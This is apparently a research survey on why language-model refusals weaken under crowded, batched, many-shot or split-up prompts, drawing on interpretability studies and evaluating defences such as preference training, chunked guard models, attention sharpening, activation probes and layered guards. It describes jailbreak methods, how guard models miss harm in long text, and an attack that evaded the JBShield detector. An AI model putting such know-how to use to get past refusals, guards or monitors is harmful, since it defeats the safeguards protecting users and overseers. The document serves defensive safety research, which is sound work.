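A strong representation of harm does not guarantee refusal either. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) studied an attack in which the attacker writes the opening words of the model's answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, a probe gave harmful requests an average harm score of 0.975 when the model answered them and 0.966 when it refused, compared with 0.055 for harmless requests. The attack could not have changed these scores, because the probe read the activation at the end of the prompt, before the attacker's words.

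The strength of the signal did matter in close cases. With a weaker version of the attack, the model refused 41 requests and answered 29. The harm score's accuracy in predicting whether it would refuse was 0.63 to 0.72, depending on the layer (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). A prompt that only partly weakened the signal could therefore still lead the model to answer some requests it would otherwise refuse.

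In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026), Yin, Han and Li examined attacks that do change the prompt. They ran about 10,000 attacks of several kinds, including many-shot prompts, on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. They kept only the attacks that turned a refusal into a harmful answer, 378 for Llama-2-7B and 176 for Llama-3-8B. They then measured how much each attention head contributed to the refusal direction at the end of the prompt.

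About 20 attention heads in each model, mostly in the first four layers, contributed much less under attack. A similar number, mostly in the middle layers, contributed more. To test whether the weakened heads mattered, the team pushed those heads' outputs away from refusal while each model read plain harmful requests. Changing eight heads raised the attack success rate from about zero to 95% in Llama-3-8B and 82% in Llama-2-7B. Changing about 20 random heads raised it to only 4% and 10%.

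Yin and colleagues also traced these contributions back to individual tokens. The words of the harmful request had much the same effect on both groups of heads, but the added jailbreak text had a median contribution of about −1.5 standard deviations to the first group and +1.5 to the second, measured from the average for harmless prompts. The added text therefore lowered the first group's readings itself, rather than just diluting the request. Neutral filler would contribute roughly zero, so it could bring a head's reading closer to the harmless average but could not push it below.

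The team concludes that attacks bypass the model's safety signals without erasing them, but the signals did weaken. In the middle layers, the average size of the heads' contributions was 44% lower under attack than for plain harmful requests in Llama-2-7B, and 28% lower in Llama-3-8B. The team measured contributions to the refusal direction, so the remaining activity could be a leftover refusal signal too weak to cause a refusal, rather than a separate recognition of harm.

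Models may not always keep recognising harm this well under load. *HARC* (2026) found that the harmfulness and refusal directions differ most in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B, which would allow a prompt to activate one without the other. But the summary of *HARC* describes jailbreaks as suppressing both directions before the answer begins, so an attack may weaken the harm signal as well as refusal.

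The near-perfect probe scores also come mostly from plain requests. In *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, Swain and Dutta (2026) tried to separate harmless prompts from harmful ones that the model had refused, using the average difference between harmful and harmless activations. The prompts came from a large public collection made for jailbreak research. The accuracy score was 0.55 for Gemma-2-2B and 0.45 for Qwen3-8B, about the same as guessing. A direction that works on plain requests may therefore work poorly on more varied prompts, including crowded ones.

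### Why a model may not act on what it recognises

A feature can be inactive for two reasons. The prompt may contain nothing that would activate it, or other active features may hold it down. Swain and Dutta looked for safety features of the second kind in five models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. For a given safety feature, they calculated

suppression = sum over the active features that push it down of (that feature's strength × the size of its negative effect).

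This is the negative half of the interference formula, applied to features that affect refusal. It is perhaps the closest existing measurement to the one required to test the overload hypothesis. However, the negative effects may not be accidental results of crowding. For example, training could have taught a model to reduce a harm signal when a prompt shows signs of fiction.

The researchers selected 50 candidate features in each model and switched them off one at a time. Depending on the model, 78% to 100% of the candidates turned at least one refusal into compliance when switched off, and the most influential did so in 82.5% of trials. They then used an automated attack to reword refused requests until the model answered. In the three models trained as assistants, suppression of the highest-ranked features rose to two to four times its earlier level, and their activity fell by up to 80%.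 In Qwen3-8B, however, four of the ten features examined became more active.

To test for cause and effect, Swain and Dutta left the prompt unchanged and strengthened only the features that suppress a safety feature. Making them eight times as strong lowered the safety feature's activity by 42% and turned 29% of refusals into compliance. The same change to random features lowered its activity by 6% and turned 5% of refusals into compliance. Weakening the suppression or restoring a single safety feature rarely brought refusal back, so refusal probably depends on several features together.

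None of this shows that crowding suppresses safety features, because the measure counts only effects that push a feature down. A prompt with more active features could score higher even if other features pushed the safety feature up by the same amount. A direct test would add harmless questions to a harmful one and track the total upward and downward effects on the safety feature, along with the feature's activity.

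Backup refusal features could help explain why restoring one feature achieves so little. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) searched Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B for sets of features whose removal turned refusals into harmful answers. Many of the features they found were inactive before the removal (77 of 110 in Llama and 1,656 of 2,538 in Gemma). Removing the full sets produced harmful answers to about 600 of 861 harmful requests in Llama and about 280 in Gemma, while removing only the active features produced 372 and 103. Prakash and colleagues infer that the inactive features are backups that switch on when others are removed.

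It is less clear that these backups detect harm. In Llama, 74% of them switched on at the formatting tokens, nearly always the first token of the text. That token comes before the request, so its activation cannot contain information about the request.

If refusal has backup mechanisms, random interference is a less likely cause of failure, because it would have to disable many features at once. Dilution could affect many at once more easily, since it weakens everything that depends on attention to the harmful content.

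Refusal can also fail when a model acts instead of writing. Gupta and colleagues gave five models matched versions of harmful requests, with and without tools, such as one for placing trades. With tools, the models made unsafe tool calls for 10% to 52% of the requests they had refused in ordinary chat. Weaker activation along the refusal direction predicted unsafe calls with 0.76 to 0.86 accuracy.

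Restoring the activation to its level in chat had a smaller effect. It prevented 13% to 34% of the unsafe calls in four models and 90% in Gemma 3 27B, mainly because the models made no call. Of the calls they still made, 80% to 96% were unsafe. The refusal signal therefore predicted these failures much better than it controlled them.

The team's choice of directions may partly explain this result, since only the direction for Command R 7B passed the original method's check. Restoring that direction prevented 34% of unsafe calls, but there were only about 36 such calls. This experiment may also have involved some load, because the descriptions of five tools lengthen a prompt. But the team did not vary the number of tools, and worded the requests differently when tools were available.

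Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026) report a result that appears to contradict Swain and Dutta's account of suppression. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, they compared how features influence one another in Llama-2-7B during 30 harmless prompts and 30 attempted jailbreaks. Changes in the strongest paths through the network predicted which attacks succeeded (a correlation of 0.46), but the number of suppressed features did not (−0.13). They conclude that successful attacks bypass safety features without turning them off.

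This is weak evidence against suppression. Only four attacks succeeded, and the measure counted only features that were active on the harmless prompt and much weaker on the attack. Safety features should be mostly inactive when someone asks about cooking, so the measure would have missed them. Swain and Dutta made the more useful comparison, between a refused request and a successful rewording of it.

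The path measure would probably not work on crowded prompts either, because they often mix unrelated subjects. When Wagle and colleagues ran it on 500 more pairs with unrelated subjects, the result was exactly zero every time because the two maps had no paths in common.

Of the studies in this section so far, only one used any crowded prompts, and it did not analyse them separately.

| Study | What weakened refusal | Load |
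|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Further training on harmless data | Not varied |
| *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* | An attacker's opening words for the answer | Not varied |
| Yin and colleagues | Several jailbreaks, including many-shot prompts | Heavy in some prompts, with no separate results |
| Swain and Dutta | Rewording, for example as fiction | Not varied |
| Prakash and colleagues | Removal of features | Not varied |
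| Gupta and colleagues | Access to tools | Always five tool descriptions |
| Wagle and colleagues | Role-play, changes of subject and similar attacks | Not varied |

### Refusal has to fail before competence

As with the padded agent tasks, the danger depends on both compliance and competence. As a rough measure,

expected harm = probability of compliance × quality of the answer,

where quality runs from 0 to 1. Suppose a model complies with 2% of harmful requests asked alone and gives answers with a quality of 0.9. The expected harm is 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018. If a crowded prompt raises compliance to 55% and lowers quality to 0.8, the expected harm is 0.55 × 0.8 = 0.44, about 24 times as much. Quality would have to fall to about 0.03 before the crowded prompt was no more dangerous than the single request. The compliance rates are those of Llama-3.1-8B in the batch experiment, but the quality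 figures are only illustrative.

The formula counts a half-correct answer as half as harmful as a fully correct one, which is often wrong because one mistake can ruin a ten-step procedure. If load lowered the chance of getting each step right from 98% to 93%, the chance of getting all ten right would fall from 82% to 48%. A decline in competence therefore gives more protection on long tasks than on short ones. Refusal and competence can also decline together, as they did for Mistral-7B in the haystack study.

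*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* tested the two separately. The researchers split 100 harmful requests into incomplete parts and gave models the parts either alone or scattered through book text. A neutral final question asked the model to use the information. In a control, one of the inserted sentences stated the whole request. The table shows the share of responses that did not fulfil the harmful goal, averaged over 15 models.

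| How the prompt presents the goal | No book text | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated in full | 100% | 96% | 95% |
| Two parts | 60% | 46% | 45% |
| Three linked parts | 54% | 43% | 41% |
| Four parts with a missing link | 52% | 40% | 40% |

Most of the drop in safety came from models having to infer the goal of the request. Splitting the request lowered the share of safe responses by about 45 percentage points before the researchers added any book text. Adding the longest text lowered it by another 13 points on average, although Qwen3-Next-80B became safer as the text grew.

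The models could still do the task when the goals were harmless. GPT-OSS-20B worked out 95% to 100% of harmless goals split in the same way, at every text length. With 64,000 tokens of text, it fulfilled about half of the harmful ones. GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar gap between harmless and harmful goals. The overload hypothesis requires this order of failure, in which models stop refusing while they can still find and combine information.

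The control for stated requests is less convincing. At 64,000 tokens, GPT-OSS-20B found only 75% of the harmless goals that appeared in full, so it may have responded safely to some stated harmful requests because it missed them. The average share of safe responses to stated requests was high, but Gemini 3 Flash's share fell from 100% to 55%.

The researchers also read GPT-OSS-20B's written reasoning about requests split into parts within 16,000 tokens of text. When the model used little reasoning, 73% of its responses combined the parts without identifying the goal as harmful, and another 20% included a warning but complied anyway. With the most reasoning, these shares fell to 13% and 10%. Judging by this reasoning, most of the unsafe responses at every level of effort occurred because the model failed to recognise the harm.

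Batch prompts seem to cause a different failure, since they contain the harmful question in plain words and a probe can still detect the harm. "Refusal fails under load" may therefore describe at least two problems. The model may fail to recognise that the goal is harmful, or it may represent the harm but not use that information when it begins its answer.

### More room, or more competence left over?

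Greater capability could affect expected harm in two ways. A stronger model might tolerate more load before its refusals weaken, so it would comply less often. It might also keep more of its competence once refusal has failed, so its harmful answers would be of higher quality. The second effect can outweigh the first. If compliance fell from 55% to 40% but quality rose from 0.6 to 0.9, expected harm (compliance times quality) would rise from 0.33 to 0.36.

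There is good evidence that stronger models keep more of their competence when jailbroken. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude models' accuracy on harmless biology questions with and without 28 jailbreaks. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% when it could reason at length.

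Part of this loss looks like an effect of load. Jailbreaks that added more tokens generally reduced accuracy more, with a rank correlation of 0.69. This held for both the 19 jailbreaks that encode the text and the nine that do not. For the stronger models, losses also tended to be larger on tests that required more reasoning. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a complicated jailbreak may use capacity that the model needs for multi-step reasoning, but they did not test this. A simpler explanation for the encoded prompts is that weaker models often could not decode them. Success at decoding closely tracked accuracy on the questions.

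Even the strongest model, Opus 4.6, sometimes did much worse under load. In a preliminary test on an agent task, a version trained only to be helpful lost 40% of its performance on average. This is consistent with small errors accumulating over a long procedure.

These figures measure only the quality of answers, because the questions were harmless and the models had nothing to refuse. Most of the jailbreaks do not get past the safeguards Anthropic now uses. Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, tried ten ways of asking with each jailbreak and kept the best result, so a less persistent attacker would lose more accuracy. All the models belong to one family, and Anthropic has since released stronger ones, which would probably lose less accuracy if the trend continued.

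The evidence is mixed on whether stronger models can handle more load before refusal fails. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* includes three pairs of models, each with a smaller and a larger model from the same developer. The table averages the results for the three kinds of split request, so each figure covers 300 responses.

| Model | Safe responses, no book text | Safe responses, 64,000 tokens |
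|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 52% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 89% | 48% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91% | 40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 27% | 6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35% | 15% |

Without book text, the larger model in each of the three pairs gave slightly more safe responses than the smaller one. With 64,000 tokens of book text, it gave fewer in two of the pairs. Sonnet's share of safe responses fell by 29 percentage points and Haiku's by 4, so Sonnet's greater capability did not make it more resistant to the added text. The models in a pair may also differ in their safety training. A smaller model could look safer because it failed to combine the parts, but GPT-OSS-20B's results on harmless goals make that unlikely for that model.

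Comparing one model at different reasoning efforts avoids the problem of different training, and it gives the opposite result. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* reports that raising GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning effort from low to high increased its safe responses from 72% to 92% without book text, and from 12% to 63% with 64,000 tokens of it. The researchers suggest that working out the goal and recognising its harm compete for a limited amount of reasoning. This is a kind of overload, but the limit is on the reasoning a model does before it answers, not on space inside an activation. In refusal dilution, by contrast, long reasoning about a harmless puzzle weakened the refusal signal, so what a model reasons about may matter more than how long it reasons.

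The lookup and many-shot attacks also gave conflicting results on the effect of model size. The evidence is therefore stronger for the more worrying effect of capability, which is that stronger models keep more of their competence under complicated prompts. Their refusals do not reliably become harder to weaken.

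## Defences

Each explanation of why crowded prompts weaken refusal suggests its own defence, so testing a defence also tests the explanation behind it. This evidence is indirect, because a defence can work for reasons its designers did not anticipate.

| Suspected cause | Defence it suggests |
|---|---|
| Gaps in safety training | Train the model on crowded prompts |
| Learning from examples | Stop invented dialogues from looking like real ones |
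| Diluted attention | Check each part separately, or sharpen attention |
| Harm detected but not acted on | Read the signal of harm directly from the activations |
| Disguised intent | Check the answer as well as the prompt |
| Limited capacity | Limit the length of prompts or the number of tasks |

A practical defence must also let harmless requests through, run at a reasonable cost and withstand attackers who know about it. Few studies measure all three.

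### Training on batches

Kim and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4 further on 500 batches of five questions, with one harmful question at a random position in each. They compared two methods. Supervised fine-tuning shows the model a demonstration of the ideal reply, which refuses only the harmful question, and makes that reply more probable. Direct preference optimisation gives the model a safe and an unsafe reply to the same prompt and increases

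margin = log(P_new(safe) / P_old(safe)) − log(P_new(unsafe) / P_old(unsafe)),

where P_old is a reply's probability before this training and P_new its probability afterwards. The model therefore learns to avoid the unsafe reply as well as to produce the safe one.

The tests used batches of 12 questions. The table averages attack success over different positions of the harmful question, so the starting rates are lower than in the main experiment, which used the more vulnerable early positions.

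| Further training | Llama-3.1-8B, JailbreakBench | Llama-3.1-8B, StrongREJECT | Phi-4, JailbreakBench | Phi-4, StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.3% | 49.2% | 28.3% | 34.5% |
| Demonstrations | 23.8% | 29.8% | 10.0% | 9.9% |
| Preferences | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Preference training worked on larger batches than those used in training, and on new harmful questions. On Llama-3.1-8B, it also reduced attack success to zero with each of four kinds of harmless question, including some that were not in the training data. The model seems to have learned a general pattern of refusing one question in a batch.

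Kim and colleagues included demonstrations to test whether the models had seen too few batches. Since demonstrations helped less than preference training, they conclude that the main problem was the shrinking reward gap, not a lack of exposure. That does not follow, because the two methods differ in other ways. Only preference training shows the model an unsafe reply and makes it less probable. Demonstrations also spread the training over the whole reply, so if all five answers are equally long, only a fifth of the text concerns the harmful question. In preference training, the safe and unsafe replies presumably share the four harmless answers, which then largely cancel out of the margin, so the model learns mainly from the answer to the harmful question.

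Either way, the result suggests that the weakness comes from training rather than a fixed limit on capacity. Preference training on 500 single harmful requests would be a useful further control, to show whether the examples have to be batches.

Preference training only partly restored the refusal signal. On a scale where a single harmless prompt scores 0 and a single harmful one scores 1, batch prompts scored 0.15 before the training and 0.40 after. The model can therefore refuse the harmful question almost every time while the signal at the end of the prompt is less than half its usual strength. An intermediate score may be appropriate when the model has to refuse one question and answer 11 others.

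This defence needs no extra computation once training is over, and it hardly changed accuracy on mathematics problems. Accuracy on batches of them rose from 76% to 79% in Llama-3.1-8B and fell from 94% to 93% in Phi-4. But mathematics problems are a weak test for unnecessary refusals, because they look nothing like harmful requests. Every training batch contained something to refuse, so the models may have learned to refuse part of any batch. Batches of harmless questions about medicines or crime would be a better test. Kim and colleagues left tests against attackers who adapt, for example by combining batches with other jailbreaks, for future work.

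### Breaking the pattern in many-shot prompts

Ackerman and Panickssery tested two defences against many-shot prompts on Llama-3.1-8B. The first, input sanitising, strips the user's text of the special markers that separate user turns from assistant turns, so an attacker has to imitate them with made-up labels. The second was fine-tuning on about 4,000 examples, including ordinary conversations, number puzzles and many-shot attacks followed by a proper reply. Half of the attacks used made-up labels.

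The researchers wanted to know which part of the power law, −log P = C × n^(−α) + K, the defences would change. A defence can raise C, the starting level, or reduce α, the rate at which further examples help the attacker. On a graph with logarithmic scales and K at zero, C determines the intercept and α the slope. With the earlier made-up values of C = 10 and α = 0.5, the harmful answer reaches a probability of 29% after 64 examples. Doubling C would raise the number of examples needed to 256, which still fits in a long prompt. Halving α would raise it to 4,096.

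Ackerman and Panickssery's fine-tuning flattened the slope, whereas Anil and colleagues' training had changed only the intercept. In three of four datasets, the slope disappeared or reversed slightly, so further examples no longer helped the attacker. In the fourth, they still helped a little. Ackerman and Panickssery attribute this resistance to the made-up labels in their training data. Without those labels, it did not extend beyond the training set.

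Two chat models judged the replies to the longest attacks, which had 28 or 48 examples. The table shows the share they judged inappropriate.

| Defence | Three sets of harmful questions | Insults aimed at the user |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21–46% | 96–97% |
| Input sanitising | 0–1% | 54–73% |
| Fine-tuning | 1–4% | 0–3% |
| Both | 0–3% | 1–2% |

Input sanitising replaces the markers but leaves the same concepts in the prompt and hardly changes its length, yet harmful answers to the questions almost disappeared. Overload and dilution cannot easily explain this result, but learning from examples can, if the model copies the earlier replies only when it recognises them as an assistant's. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that this small model had trouble reading unfamiliar labels, so sanitising may help larger models less.

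Longer prompts could still defeat the fine-tuning. In the dataset where a slope remained, Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that the fine-tuned model would begin to fail at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. They describe this as four times the model's context window, but Kim, Lee and colleagues gave the same model prompts of about 128,000 tokens.

The fine-tuned model refused fewer harmless requests than before and was just as good at learning a new task from examples. It scored 7.7 out of 10 on a test of conversation, compared with 7.9 before, a difference that could be due to chance. But when judges directly compared the two models' replies in long harmless conversations, they preferred the original model 52% to 59% of the time and the fine-tuned one 18% to 23%. The made-up labels represent an attacker who adapts to sanitising, but the study includes no attack designed to defeat the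 fine-tuning.

### Checking the parts separately

A guard model's protection does not depend on the chat model's refusals, but crowding weakens guards too. Kim and colleagues measured how often three commonly used guards detected a harmful question as the batch of questions around it grew.

| Questions in the prompt | Llama Guard 4 | OpenAI Moderation | Azure AI Content Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
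| 1 | 92% | 69% | 37% |
| 3 | 63% | 57% | 22% |
| 5 | 46% | 50% | 19% |
| 7 | 34% | 49% | 18% |
| 9 | 27% | 43% | 19% |

The researchers also considered a filter that blocks text to which a language model assigns a low probability. It would be useless here, because a batch containing a harmful question looks more like ordinary text than the question does alone.

Checking each question separately should return Llama Guard 4 to its 92%, but this requires software that can tell where one question ends and the next begins. For long texts without such divisions, Chen, Wu and Hu developed chunked detection as part of *LongGuard*. The system first runs the guard on the full text, so that the chunks cannot overturn a correct detection. If the guard finds nothing, the system cuts the text into consecutive chunks of 64 to 512 words, runs the guard on each and flags the whole text if any chunk is flagged.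 It chooses the chunk size based on the text's length and whether the text is a prompt or a reply.

The table gives averages for six guards. F1, scored out of 100, combines the share of harmful texts a guard catches with the share of its flags that are correct. The last column gives results for a second method, which sharpens attention in selected heads.

| Test | Measure | Guard alone | With chunks | With sharpened heads |
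|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful text among Wikipedia passages | F1 | 65 | 82 | 76 |
| Many-shot prompts | Share caught | 74% | 100% | 80% |
| Harmful request in long harmless text | Share caught | 65% | 81% | 75% |
| Long replies, first set | F1 | 52 | 78 | 71 |
| Long replies, second set | F1 | 54 | 76 | 69 |

Most of the improvement came from guards that had done badly on long texts. PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard, which were already fairly reliable, hardly changed. The perfect score on many-shot prompts is also less impressive because harmful examples fill these prompts, so nearly every chunk contains something to catch. Without chunking, one guard had caught only 11% of these prompts, mainly because 88% of its outputs contained no valid verdict. Chen, Wu and Hu attribute this to the examples in the prompts, which suggests that a guard can also start continuing a pattern in its input.

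Chunking works well, but its success does not show that dilution is the cause. A chunk contains less text and fewer concepts, and its length is closer to that of the guard's training data, so chunking removes the conditions for dilution, interference and a training gap together.

#### False alarms add up

The main cost is that every chunk gives the guard another chance to make a mistake. If the guard wrongly flags a harmless chunk with probability f, and its errors are independent, then for a harmless text of N chunks

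probability of a false alarm = 1 − (1 − f)^N.

If a guard checks a text in 100 chunks, a false alarm rate of 0.1% per chunk means that the system flags 9.5% of harmless texts, and a rate of 1% means that it flags 63%. To keep that share to 1% or less, the guard could wrongly flag only about one harmless chunk in 10,000.

Chen, Wu and Hu found the same trend. With 64-word chunks, the guards wrongly flagged 22% of harmless 256-word texts and 75% of harmless 32,768-word texts. With 512-word chunks, the rate rose from 14% to 35%. Adjusting the chunk size to the text gave an overall rate of 29%, compared with 17% for the guards alone.

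These rates may not carry over to ordinary use. The harmless test texts came from safety benchmarks, many of which include harmless material that looks suspicious, so typical texts might cause fewer false alarms. But the team had already removed any filler passage that a guard flagged, which made the filler less likely than usual to cause false alarms. The system needed moderately more computing than a single check, processing 1.4 times as many tokens for the shortest texts and 2.9 times as many for the longest.

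#### What separate checks miss

Checking a text in chunks cannot detect harm that arises only when the parts are combined. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* used harmful goals of this kind, and a guard that reads one fragment at a time is unlikely to flag any of them. The check of the full text could in principle detect the connection, but long texts weaken that check. A chunk boundary can also split a single harmful request in two. Chunking can cause false alarms as well, because a paragraph that looks alarming alone may be harmless as part of a crime novel.

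Chen, Wu and Hu did not test attackers who know how the system divides a text. Their tests with many-shot prompts and long harmless text used existing attacks, which were designed to defeat chat models rather than chunking.

### Sharpening attention

If dilution is the problem, making attention more selective is a more direct remedy. Attention sharpening does this by dividing a head's scores by a temperature T below 1 before the softmax, so that a raw weight of w becomes w^(1/T).

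In the earlier example, 20 harmful tokens, each with a raw weight of 10, received 0.7% of a head's attention beside 30,000 filler tokens. Lowering T to 0.5 raises each harmful token's weight to 100 and their combined share to about 6%. At T = 0.3, the weight is about 2,150 and the share 59%. But sharpening only amplifies existing differences in a head's scores, so if the head scores another part of the prompt above the harmful request, sharpening moves attention even further from the request.

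For this reason, Chen, Wu and Hu sharpened only the 1% to 10% of heads in each guard that most consistently picked out harmful text. Scores across the five tests rose by 13 points on average, compared with 22 for chunking. Sharpening wrongly flagged 22% of harmless texts, fewer than chunking did, and processed at most 1.8 times as many tokens as a single check. It requires access to the guard's internal workings, so a company cannot use it on a guard it reaches only through another company's service.

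Sharpening leaves the text unchanged, so its success is better evidence for dilution than the success of chunking is. On the longest texts, the best single setting for sharpening raised the average F1 score from 40 to 56, while the best chunk size raised it to 78. Dilution in these heads therefore leaves part of the drop in performance unexplained.

Hu and colleagues instead sharpened every attention head in four chat models, keeping the total attention to the prompt the same. Of the jailbreak prompts that had all succeeded on the undefended models, an average of 51% still succeeded after sharpening, ranging from 28% on Gemma2-9B to 75% on Mistral-7B. The method requires no extra computation but slightly lowered the quality of ordinary answers. A judge preferred the models' answers to those of an older reference model 81% of the time, down from 83%.

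SmoothLLM, an earlier defence that runs the model on 20 randomly altered copies of each prompt, reduced attack success further, to 29%. But it needed 20 times as much processing, and the models' answers won only 66% of the comparisons.

Hu and colleagues also tested an attacker who optimises prompts against the sharpened models. The attacker's average success rate was 42% without the defence, 34% with moderate sharpening and 23% with strong sharpening. Strong sharpening also does more damage to ordinary answers. Nearly all the improvement was in models that were vulnerable to begin with. Strong sharpening cut the attacker's success rate from 63% to 11% in Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 11% to 9% in Llama-3.1-8B.

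These tests involved little load. The many-shot prompts had only eight examples because longer ones did not fit in memory, so it is not known whether sharpening every head would help a chat model given a 30,000-token prompt.

### Reading the model's activations

In batch prompts, the signal of harm in the model's activations is strong at the harmful question and fades before the answer begins. A probe that reads activations throughout the prompt could therefore catch harmful questions that the model registers internally but does not refuse. It would need little extra compute, because the model produces these activations anyway. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) puts the compute for such a probe at roughly a millionth of that for a separate language model used as a monitor.

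*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), on detectors for Google's Gemini models, reports that existing probe designs generalised poorly from short inputs to long ones. Simple probes face the same trade-off as guard models. Averaging the score over all tokens dilutes the signal from a short harmful passage, while taking the highest score makes a false alarm more likely as the text grows.

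New probe designs solved the length problem, but reliable detection across different kinds of input also required varied training data. Pairing probes with a language model instructed to classify the text gave the best accuracy for the compute used. The probe, which needs little compute, can screen everything and pass doubtful cases to the slower classifier. This would also limit the damage from accumulated false alarms. The tests covered requests for help with cyberattacks and included attackers who adapted to the probes. Google now uses probes of this kind in Gemini.

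*Prompted to Discriminate* improves probes by ending the prompt with a request to classify the text, then reading the activations. Even a request that named no criterion, only the options A and B, made harmful prompts easier to separate from harmless ones. Naming the real criterion mattered mainly when the detector had to keep false alarms very low. The method could suit prompts crowded with concepts by leading the model to bring information about harm to the last position. Nobody has shown this, and the study did not test multi-turn conversations or records of tool use.

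A probe also fits only the model whose activations it was trained on. The detector in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (November 2026) applies one fixed policy to one model. It is still unknown whether the detector works on other deployed systems or resists a model that deliberately tries to evade it.

#### A detector broken and rebuilt

The jailbreak detector JBShield shows why tests against adaptive attackers matter. It looks for two signals in a model's activations, one for harmful content and one for a jailbreak attempt, and flags a prompt only if both are present. Its developers reported an attack success rate of 0% in some settings. Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, then designed an attack to evade it. Because weakening either signal is enough to avoid detection, the attack succeeded 46% of the time on average across five settings on Llama-3-8B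 and 53% in the best of them, and recalibrating the detector did not help.

Derya and Sunar then built a replacement that measures how closely the activations align with the refusal direction at the last five tokens in each of three layers, giving 15 numbers per prompt. It learns what these numbers normally look like from 100 harmless and 100 plain harmful prompts, and flags any prompt that resembles neither group. It does not flag plain harmful requests, which it leaves to the model to refuse.

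When set to wrongly flag 5% of normal prompts, the new detector caught all 164 prompts from the attack that had defeated JBShield. At a false alarm rate of 1%, it caught 81%. An attacker with full knowledge of the new detector succeeded 7% of the time and needed 13 times as many steps. Derya and Sunar suggest that the attacker's two aims conflict, because suppressing the refusal signal makes the 15 numbers look abnormal.

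The conflict may be weaker for prompts in natural language. The new detector caught 58% of prompts from PAIR, an attack that writes fluent prompts, while JBShield caught 77%. The new detector missed more because the prompts' activations resembled those of harmless prompts. Batch prompts could present the same problem because their wording is ordinary and their refusal scores are close to those of harmless prompts. The study tested only one model and did not test batch prompts.

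### Combining defences

Different defences may miss different attacks, so a system could use several. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) compared 15 defences, alone and in combination. They started with 19 attacks and kept five to represent the rest. The defences were guards that check the prompt, changes to the prompt such as a reminder to act responsibly, and guards that check the answer.

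Reminders and similar changes had little effect, each reducing attack success by 2% to 18%, and the best combination of them reduced it by 31%. The best single guard on prompts reduced it by 80%, and the best single guard on answers reduced it by 71%. Luo and Han recommend three combinations of defences for different priorities.

| Priority | Combination | Reduction in attack success | Change in answer quality | Added delay |
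|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Two prompt guards, a reminder and three answer guards | 97% | −9% | 2.2 seconds |
| Answer quality | Two prompt guards and two answer guards | 95% | −8% | 0.5 seconds |
| Low memory use | Two prompt guards | 87% | −10% | None |

The layers miss some of the same attacks. In the second combination, the prompt guards alone cut attack success by 82% and the answer guards alone by 84%. If their failures were independent, about 3% of the original successes would remain, but 5% remained. The overlap could be greater for crowded prompts, since long text weakens guards at both stages.

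The combinations also worked on two newer models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, reducing attack success by 85% to 100%. The increase in unnecessary refusals was clearer on these models. Without the defences, they refused none of 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The two larger combinations blocked 7% to 8% of these prompts, and the pair of prompt guards blocked about 1%.

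Luo and Han chose the attacks by their success on undefended models, so the results do not show how well the combinations would work against an attacker who adapts. One of the five attacks involves some load because it hides a request in a series of harmless ones, but the reported averages combine all five. Luo and Han also left out the strongest commercial models because the attacks almost never worked on them in early trials.

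#### Checking the answers

Checks on answers are particularly useful against disguised requests, because the answer may state openly what the prompt concealed. But these checks can also be overloaded. In Chen, Wu and Hu's tests, the guards did even worse on long replies than on harmful texts placed among Wikipedia passages, until the team split the replies into chunks.

When a prompt contains a batch of questions, a system could pair each answer with its question and run guard models on each pair. Kim and colleagues scored their experiments in a similar way, using a majority vote of three guards, so the same vote would by definition have caught every success they counted. This does not prove that the defence would work well in practice. A real system would not know which question was harmful, so it would have to run the guards on all 12 pairs, with 12 chances of a false alarm, and the vote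 could not reveal harmful answers that the guards missed.

### Limiting length or the number of tasks

If overloading worked only by exhausting a model's capacity, the simplest defence would be to give the model less to handle. A limit on prompt length would stop many-shot prompts with hundreds of examples, but it would also stop people from asking about long documents. It would not stop batch prompts, which need only about 900 tokens.

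A limit on the number of questions would have to be very low, because even batches of seven often succeeded. Answering each question in a separate call would be more effective, since a harmful question sent alone with the batch's instructions succeeded at most 3% of the time.

Separate calls lose the efficiency that makes batching attractive, because each call repeats the shared instructions. Suppose 12 questions of 50 tokens each share 300 tokens of instructions. One batch contains 900 tokens, while 12 separate prompts contain 4,200. The difference grows with the length of the instructions, although a system that stores and reuses its processing of them could avoid much of the extra work. Separate calls are also unsuitable when one task depends on the result of another. Like chunking, they would miss a harmful goal split across several innocent-looking questions.
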